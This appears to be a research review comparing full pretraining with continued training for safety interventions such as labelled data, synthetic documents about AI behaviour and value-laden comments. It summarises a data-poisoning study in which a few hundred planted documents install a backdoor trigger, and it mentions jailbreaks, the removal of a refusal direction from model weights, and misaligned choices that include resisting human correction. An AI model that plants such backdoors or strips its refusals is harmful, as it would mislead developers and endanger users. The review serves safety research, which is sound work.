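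They first tried the check on ordinary benchmarks, which they expected to affect one another, and it detected such effects. For example, training on the answers to ARC-Easy raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, by 6.2 points. They found no significant effects between the experiments in their own run. The result was the same with a later checkpoint and with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

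The check assumes that 100 steps are enough to reveal interference that might build up over 100,000. Wei and colleagues used more compute to test their own insertions for interference. They trained three models from scratch, each with texts from only one area (copyright, privacy or test questions), and compared them with a model trained with texts from all three. The results matched in every area. This makes the short check's conclusion more believable, but it doesn't prove that the check is reliable, since the insertions were different.

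The check also allows a comparison they don't discuss, between full and continued training with the same intervention. One of the ten experiments inserted made-up arithmetic word problems. Bordt and Pawelczyk measured accuracy on the easiest problems, which take one step to solve, in both the full run and the short check.

| | From scratch | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 100,000 | 100 |
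| Tokens of word problems | 180 million | About 2 million |
| Fraction of the training text | 0.09% | About 1% |
| Gain in accuracy | 60.4 points | 45.4 points |

Continued training reproduced 75% of the effect with just over 1% of the dose. A dose ten times smaller still gave a gain of about 20 points, a third of the full effect.

The two runs differ much more in their remaining errors. Accuracy in the full run rose from 39.2% to 99.6%, leaving only 0.4% of answers wrong. If the checkpoint in the short run also started at about 39%, it would have finished near 85%, with roughly 15% wrong. The short run also had an advantage because the model was tested immediately after the insertion, before it had time to forget. These results are for one-step problems, the easiest part of the task. On five-step problems, the full run raised accuracy from 5.8% to 51.5%, but no one tested whether 100 training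 steps could produce a similar gain.

The gain in the short run was much smaller in larger models, at 18.2 points with 7 billion parameters and 7.6 points with 13 billion. The larger models could already solve most of the problems, so they had less room to improve. A researcher comparing a small model trained from scratch with a large model given continued training might mistake the smaller gain for a weakness of continued training.

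The check could not be used for one of the ten experiments, which removed sequences from the training text to see whether the model could still complete them. The checkpoint had already trained on those sequences many times, and Bordt and Pawelczyk note that leaving them out for 100 steps has no significant effect on what the model remembers. Late filtering has the same problem, because a short continued run can imitate an addition to the training text by making it more concentrated but has no way to strengthen a removal that is already complete.

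### Planted triggers

Data poisoning means planting documents in the training text so that a model learns something its developers don't want. In the attacks studied here, the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular phrase, the trigger. Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions asked how the number of documents an attacker needs depends on the sizes of the model and its training data.

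In their main experiments, they trained from scratch models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text with a fixed number of planted documents. These documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. They trained each size on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, and the two smaller sizes also had shorter and longer runs. A few hundred planted documents were enough to teach the behavior at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team trained every combination with three random seeds, 72 models in total, so chance differences between runs are much less of a concern than in most of the safety data studies.

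For the follow-up experiments, the researchers resumed training from checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers had published its data, intermediate checkpoints and optimizer state. This time, the trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German instead of producing nonsense. The researchers chose this behaviour to test whether their result held for a more specific change.

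In both the from-scratch and the continued runs, success depended mainly on the number of planted documents the model had trained on, and much less on their share of the text. In the continued runs, however, the model needed more planted documents in total when many of them fell in the same batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps that include planted text, however much of it each step contains. Such crowding is unlikely in a full run but common in short continued runs, where researchers concentrate the new text to make up for the shorter training. Counting tokens may therefore overstate the effective dose of a continued run.

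The model learned the planted behaviour about equally fast whether the team inserted the text at a checkpoint about a quarter of the way, halfway or almost all the way through Pythia's training. Each run used the same amount of planted text and the same low learning rate. With the original learning rates, which were higher earlier in training, the results were similar but noisier. At least for this kind of behaviour, more prior training on ordinary text did not make the model harder to change.

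The results suggest that resuming from a checkpoint approximates training from scratch well for studying the general rule that the number of planted examples matters more than their fraction of the training data. They can't show whether the effect is the same size in both arms, because one arm measured how incoherent the output became and the other measured how often its language changed. Testing the same behaviour in both arms would have allowed that comparison, but it would not have provided evidence that the rule applies to more than one behaviour.

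The near-constant number seems to conflict with the work on test questions, in which more clean text weakened the effect of the same number of copies. Wei and colleagues also found this dilution when they trained 8-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. Model size explains much of the apparent conflict. Souly and colleagues mostly increased model size and the amount of text together, and a larger model learns more from each example. Bordt and colleagues also found that, at one Chinchilla, four copies of a question raised scores by the same 15.6 points at 774 million and 1.6 billion parameters.

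That can't be the whole explanation, because Souly and colleagues also trained their two smaller sizes for half and twice the usual length, and the same number of documents still worked about equally well. But this was only a fourfold range, and the dilution of test questions was clearest over a longer one. The planted documents are also all examples of one rule, whereas each test question is a separate fact with only a few copies. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it may do little to overwrite what the model has learned about the trigger. Bordt and colleagues warn that models may forget unusual strings at a different rate from benchmark questions.

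When Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia on clean text, the planted behaviour faded slowly. The rate depended on how they had mixed the planted documents into the earlier text, even among models that all showed the behaviour almost perfectly reliably at the start of the clean training. They tried only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about which makes the behaviour last longest. Two continued runs can therefore look identical immediately after an intervention but differ a few thousand steps later, and a single test right after the intervention would miss the difference.

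## Why continued training matched some effects and shrank others

Each effect below is the change from that arm's own control, unless the entry gives a score. In cells with two figures, the from-scratch figure comes first.

| Intervention | Dose in tokens | Outcome | Effect | Share reproduced | Fair pair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on personal data (Korbak and colleagues) | 3.3 billion; 1.7 or 0.3 billion | Hits per 1,000 characters | Scores of 1.3; 1.8 or 2.3 | Unknown without the control's score | Mostly, but with a lower learning rate in the continued arm |
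| Rewritten endings of unsafe passages (Tan and colleagues) | 690 million; 66 million | Safe outputs | +11.5 points; +11.0 | 96% | No, the from-scratch models were barely coherent |
| The same rewrites with a judge | 690 million; 66 million | Safe outputs | +12.3; +9.5 | 77% | No, same control |
| Documents about good AI behaviour (Tice and colleagues) | 5.5 billion; 0.5 billion | Misaligned choices, base model | −35.5; −43.8 | 123% | Mostly, but the continued arm has no control of its own |
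| The same documents | 5.5 billion; 0.5 billion | Misaligned choices after post-training | −21.7; −19.7 | 91% | As above |
| Documents about AI misbehaving | 5.5 billion; 0.5 billion | Misaligned choices after post-training | −8.0; +10.8 | −135% | As above |
| First-person comments (Minder and colleagues) | 2.7 billion in both | Risky choices in dilemmas | −18; about +1 | None | Mostly, but the late stage was unusually long |
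| The same comments | 2.7 billion in both | Hard questions about values | +18; about +4 | About 22% | As above |
| The same comments | 2.7 billion in both | Successful jailbreaks | Late at least as good | 100% or more | As above |
| Arithmetic problems (Bordt and Pawelczyk) | 180 million; about 2 million | One-step problems solved | +60.4; +45.4 | 75% | Mostly, but the short run had no time to forget |
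| Filter against hazardous biology (O'Brien and colleagues) | 550 billion; never trained | Cloze questions | −11.9; forecast near 0 | Forecast only | No continued arm |
| Package of safety data (Sam and colleagues) | In the mix for 600 billion; 480 or 240 billion | Attack success | Charts only | Unknown | No, late starts followed safe text |
| Leaked test questions (Bordt and colleagues) | 4 to 144 copies; 4 copies | Accuracy, and how fast it fades | Faded at broadly similar speeds | Not meaningful | No, models and text differ |
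| Planted triggers (Souly and colleagues) | Fixed numbers of documents | Gibberish; a switch to German | Same rule in both arms | Not meaningful | No, behaviours differ |

The shares range from −135% to 123%, so no single conversion factor can predict from-scratch results from continued-training results. The shares can also differ widely within one model. Late comments worked as well as early ones against jailbreaks but had no effect on moral dilemmas.

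### A smaller dose

Most of the continued-training runs received about a tenth as much intervention text as the from-scratch runs, or less. Within a single training recipe, less text usually meant a smaller effect. The personal-data scores correlate with the number of labelled tokens, and giving the short run a tenth as many arithmetic problems lowered its gain from 45 points to about 20.

Across recipes, the size of the dose predicts very little about how much of an effect continued training reproduces. Continued training reproduced 91% of the effect of the documents about good AI behaviour with an eleventh of the dose, and 75% of the effect of the arithmetic problems with about a ninetieth. The shorter run with labels also used about a tenth of the full dose, but it reproduced only about 40% of the effect if its control scored around 3 hits per 1,000 characters.

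The likely reason is that each effect levels off at some dose, and some studies came closer to that dose than others. In the study by Korbak and colleagues, toxicity scores were still falling when training ended, so more labelled text would have lowered them further. Tice and colleagues had about 190,000 tokens of documents per test question even in their late runs, which is probably more than a model needs to learn the answer.

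In two cases, the results differed even though the dose was the same. In one, two late schedules for the documents about good behaviour each used half a billion tokens, but after post-training one reproduced 49% of the from-scratch effect and the other 91%.

Minder and colleagues ran a better test, because their early and late models learned from the same comments. Besides the dilemmas, they wrote 678 four-choice questions about their list of values, in which every option sounds defensible but only one fits the list. On the 217 hardest questions, adding the comments early raised scores by about 18 points over ordinary training, while adding them late raised scores by about 4, a difference that a smaller number of tokens can't explain.

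Adding safety prompts to post-training didn't close the gap either. The team varied their share from zero to 60% of 300,000 conversations. Resistance to jailbreaks improved, mostly with the first 5%, but the results on values and dilemmas hardly changed.

Souly and colleagues found, however, that planted documents work less well when many of them fall in the same batch, so the number of training steps that include the new text may be a better measure of dose than the number of tokens. The early comments were spread over about 254,000 steps and the late ones over about 73,000, which gives the late model less than a third of the early dose by this measure. The late model still learned to resist jailbreaks just as well, so the smaller dose could explain the weaker effect on values only if values need many more steps than refusals do.

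### What the model learned before

Korbak and colleagues suspected that starting the intervention late works less well because the model first has to unlearn bad behaviour. Their results fit this explanation, but they fit equally well with the explanation that a late start gives the model less training with the intervention.

The best evidence for some version of the idea is a comparison that Minder and colleagues report only in an appendix. They put two models through the same late stage of training on comments. Measured before post-training, the rate of risky choices in the dilemmas fell from 67.1% to 56.9% in the model that had trained on comments from the start, but hardly changed in the model that had trained only on ordinary text. The text, the stage and the learning rate were the same, so the difference must come from what each model had learned earlier, or from chance.

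But the ordinary model hadn't obviously learned anything bad that the comments had to overcome. Its choices in the dilemmas favored Learning and Creativity most, while the models with early comments favored Truthfulness and Justice most. The ordinary model had also trained on billions of tokens that a classifier rated as harmful, yet late comments still made it resist jailbreaks. Earlier learning seems to interfere with some changes and not others, and the harmfulness of what the model learned doesn't explain which.

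An experiment that didn't involve unwanted behaviour supports this wider reading. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) compares models that trained on abstract data, which isn't natural language, before, during or after their language training. All the models were then fine-tuned to answer questions. With the same amounts of both kinds of data, the abstract data helped most when it came first and less when it was inserted partway through. When it came last, it brought no average improvement over language training alone. Learning ordinary language first can apparently make a model lose the ability to benefit from some kinds of text.

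Other cases count against a general rule that finished models are harder to change. Pythia learned a planted trigger about as fast near the end of its training as it did a quarter of the way through. However, ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so the model had no competing habit to unlearn. Unlearning is a weaker explanation for the results of the 1.4-billion-parameter Llama model that Tan and colleagues continued to train. Its safety score reached 86.5 with plain rewriting and 91.1 with a stronger training signal, so at least part of its apparent resistance to change came from a weak signal.

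The package of safety data can't test this explanation, because the late-start models had trained on safe text and had little to unlearn.

It is also unclear whether the problem grows or shrinks in larger models. Korbak and colleagues cite evidence that larger models retain their training data more strongly, which would make late interventions weaker. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) suggests the opposite. It calls early learning "harmful" if it interferes with learning later text, whatever the content. Models with plenty of capacity for the later text recovered from such learning with little or no help, while more limited models benefited from seeing samples of the later text early. In the study by Minder and colleagues, the advantage of early comments was greater in the larger models, but those models also trained on five times as many tokens. The pairs in the table range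 from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, so size could explain some of their disagreement.

### Recency

Text often has more influence near the end of training than earlier, so a continued run can overstate an effect. The documents about AI are the clearest case. Before post-training, the continued model chose the misaligned option 8 points less often than the model trained with good documents throughout, but after post-training it chose that option 2 points more often. Timing may also have increased the measured effect of the arithmetic problems, since the model was tested on them immediately after the short run.

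The documents' position in training can't be the whole cause, because the "throughout" model also received them until the end of midtraining, though at a far lower concentration.

In the other pairs, which tested the labels, the rewrites and the package of safety data, both arms trained on the changed text until the end, at similar concentrations. Recency therefore gave the continued arms no advantage, which may be one reason they never overshot as continued training on the documents did.

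Minder and colleagues suggest recency as a reason for their jailbreak result, because recently seen comments may strengthen the refusals the model learns in post-training. But the late comments were just as recent when the model was tested on the dilemmas, and they made no difference there. Recency can amplify the intended lesson only if the model has learned it from the new text.

Without a from-scratch arm, researchers can't tell whether continued training overstates or understates an effect. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which had no such arm, gives a reasonable argument for each possibility. The study added documents about compassion to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after its pretraining. The paper warns that the effect may be inflated because the model learned this material last. It also suggests that the result could be a lower bound, since Tice and colleagues found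 late documents somewhat less effective after post-training.

### Adding text and removing it

Every measured share in the table comes from an intervention that added a signal, whether a label, a rewritten passage or a new document. For the one intervention that filtered data, the table gives only a forecast. Continued training may well fail worst when the intervention removes data, but no one has measured this with a proper pair of from-scratch and continued-training runs.

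The indirect evidence is mostly consistent with this. Further training on SlimPajama barely changed the Llama model's safety score. Bordt and Pawelczyk left their one removal experiment out of their short check because 100 training steps without the text don't make a model forget it.

Minder and colleagues trained a model that never learned to predict the documents rated as harmful, and it made risky choices in the dilemmas about as often as the ordinary model. An early filter and a late one would probably give the same result on the dilemmas, because neither would change how often the model makes risky choices.

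The distinction between adding and removing doesn't explain why additions differ so much from one another. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) offers a possible reason. It describes a substitute for midtraining called grafting, which trains a small set of extra weights on synthetic documents and reuses them in models that have already been post-trained. Its results resembled those of true midtraining, at least when post-training used only 200,000 instruction examples. The paper suggests that grafting may work because learning from such documents hardly interacts with post-training. According to the paper, grafting is likely to work less well when later training depends on a behaviour already being present, for example when a developer wants to train a model out of cheating on its tasks.

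The documents about misbehaving AI look like a case of such an interaction. Early exposure to them seems to have changed how the model responded to post-training, and the late run did not reproduce this change at all. But the late documents also came before post-training, and by then the model was choosing the misaligned option 73.5% of the time, so there was misaligned behaviour to suppress. If the reversal is real, it must depend on how the model learned the behaviour, and no one has shown what that means in practice.

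### What the researchers measured

Changing only the outcome can move the share from zero to 100%, as the first-person comments show. One simple explanation is that late training changes a model's behaviour more superficially than early training does. The evidence for this is decent but inconsistent.

Minder and colleagues tested how robust the effects were by finding the direction in each model's internal activity most closely tied to refusing, then removing it from the weights. This made all the models easy to misuse, including those trained with comments from the start, but the early-comment models kept their lead on values and dilemmas. So late comments matched early ones on refusals, which were easy to remove, but fell short on the preferences that survived the removal.

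The results also depend on whether researchers test a model before or after post-training. Compared with ordinary training, early comments lowered risky choices by only 2.8 points before post-training but by 18.2 points after it. On the full set of questions about values, the gap grew from 2.8 points, which could have been chance, to 11.5. A team that tested only base models would have seen almost no reason to add the comments early. With the documents about AI, the same team would have thought late insertion worked better than it turned out to.

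Further training can also reveal differences that an immediate test misses. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on web text, then on text about music, then on instructions. In matched pairs, one model had also seen some of the music text during the first stage. The two often performed about equally on music after the second stage but differed substantially after the third, when the model with early exposure usually did better. The paper also found that the ranking of its training recipes appeared early in the third stage and then stayed the same. If this holds for safety data, a short extra training run would be enough to show whether the effect of adding data late is fragile.

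The red-teaming results fit the same pattern. Models trained with labels from the start always resisted attacks better than models that had labels only in the last tenth of training.

Several results don't fit this explanation. Training on harmless chemistry reduced refusals in all the models with comments, and adding the comments early gave no clear protection. Under SafeBeam, the models that started the safety package late resisted adversarial suffixes better than the one that started it at the beginning. Even the dilemmas had an exception, the category about resisting correction by humans, where the model with no comments did best.

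Models that started the intervention early do only slightly better on internal measurements. Sam and colleagues found a cleaner separation of safe and unsafe text, but it didn't make their models safer under ordinary sampling.

How closely the test resembles the training text may matter as much as depth. Tests of surface behaviours tend to resemble the training text more closely, because the text usually demonstrates those behaviours directly.

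### Learning rate and schedule

A low learning rate could make any late intervention look weak, and the continued-training runs used very different rates. Their peak rates were a hundredth of the from-scratch peak for the rewrites, between an eighth and all of it for the labels, and three-quarters of it for the documents about AI. The shares don't follow the same pattern as these rates. For toxicity, the longer run with labels used the same peak rate as training from scratch but still had a smaller effect. The rewrites had by far the lowest rate and still reached a share of 96%, although their proportional reduction was much smaller than with training from scratch.

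The schedule may matter more than the peak. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) tested this with mathematical text in place of safety data. The main model had 630 million parameters and had already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. The team then continued training for about 21 billion tokens, a fixed fraction of which was mathematics. They could save the mathematics for a pure block at the end or start earlier and mix it with web text. If the continued run has T steps, α is the mathematical fraction of the whole run and γ is the fraction once it appears, the mathematics has to begin at step

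τ = T(1 − α/γ)

With α at 10%, a pure block of mathematics (γ = 100%) begins 90% of the way through the run. A mixture that is one-fifth mathematics (γ = 20%) begins halfway through and contains the same number of mathematical tokens.

The earlier mixture gave a lower final loss on mathematics when the learning rate fell steadily throughout the run, but the pure block at the end gave a lower loss when the rate stayed constant. The same reversal appeared with a second model design and with different amounts of mathematics. A study that compared early and late placement under only one schedule could therefore have reached either conclusion, depending on which one it used.

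In all 19 of the team's sweeps, the best schedule kept the learning rate high when the mathematics data was introduced and lowered it only over the last 10% to 40% of the remaining steps. Minder and colleagues instead began lowering the rate as soon as they introduced the late comments, and it reached zero at the end. Training on the late comments therefore used about half the peak rate on average, while training on most of the early ones used the full peak rate. A better schedule might have made the late comments more effective.

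A different learning rate seems less likely to have helped on the dilemmas. The same run at the same rate was enough for jailbreaks, and abstract data after language training brought no average gain even at the best learning rate tested. The mathematics experiment also measured only how well a model predicted mathematical text, and learning to predict text may not be enough to change the final result. Documents added only in midtraining changed the base model strongly, so it had clearly learned from them, but the final result was weak, and most of the shortfall appeared during post-training.

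### Unequal controls and single runs

Some of the shares in the table depend heavily on the choice of controls. With different controls, the 96% for rewriting could fall to 58%, and the 91% for documents about good behaviour could be 77% or 117%.

But chance variation in a control can't explain two of the most important differences, because neither is measured against a control. After post-training, the continued models trained on good and bad documents were more than twice as far apart as the from-scratch ones, and the models with early and late comments were 19 points apart on the dilemmas.

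An unlucky training run could still explain a difference between from-scratch and continued training. Minder and colleagues trained their from-scratch models on the same batches in the same order, which removes one source of noise, but their error bars cover only the choice of test questions, not variation between training seeds. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that training is surprisingly stable across seeds, though their own capability scores moved by ten points between similar runs. Only the experiments with planted triggers repeated from-scratch training often enough to measure this variation.

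### Early, late or in between

The three best-known studies of timing give different advice. Korbak and colleagues recommend including human preferences from the start of pretraining, because none of their continued runs matched conditional training from scratch and the gap was wider for shorter runs. Tice and colleagues say developers can add documents by further training an existing base model, which would save most of the cost, and their result of 15.2% against 13.2% is good evidence for this. Sam and colleagues find that the best starting point depends on how the model generates text. Starting after 20% or 60% of training often worked best with ordinary sampling, while starting at the beginning usually worked best with SafeBeam.

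Differences in dose explain much of why the results differ. The labels' effect was still growing when training stopped, so a model that got half as many labels was bound to lose some of it. The late documents were few but targeted 2,671 specific questions. Even the latest start for the safety package left 240 billion tokens of training. Only the label study tested a late dose that was clearly too small for its purpose.

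The starting checkpoints also differed. The models that got labels late had already learned to produce insults and personal details. The model that got documents late had no strong preference between the aligned and misaligned options, so half a billion tokens of training had little to reverse. The models that got the safety package late had spent their early training on safe text. Of the three interventions, the labels lost the most effect when introduced late, as one would expect if earlier learning matters.

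The outcomes measured explain some of the remaining differences. Conditional training and SafeBeam both rely on a special token whose meaning the model has to learn, and both worked best when started early. Models trained on the documents were tested with two-choice questions that closely resembled those documents. None of these studies tested whether a late intervention gives a model preferences that carry over to unfamiliar situations, where comments added late in training failed.

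The benefit of waiting under ordinary sampling is harder to explain. Sam and colleagues suggest that safety data introduced too early may compete with learning basic language and knowledge, and leave the model with shallow rules. Their ability tests don't support this, because the earliest start scored best. Average accuracy was 37.2% with the package from the start, 36.7% with a start at 20% and 35.6% with a start at 60%. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the scores were 12.7%, 10.0% and 5.8%. If anything, the extra synthetic text helped. The interference might affect only safety behaviour, but it seems at least as likely that the benefit of the middle starts was due to chance.

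Dose could also explain the strangest entry in the table. The documents about misbehaving AI made the model better behaved after 5.5 billion tokens from the start and worse behaved after 0.5 billion at the end, but the amount and the timing both changed. A continued run with all 5.5 billion tokens and an equal amount of replay would separate the two effects. At the prices Tice and colleagues give, it would take about 400 GPU-hours and cost about $700, plus post-training.
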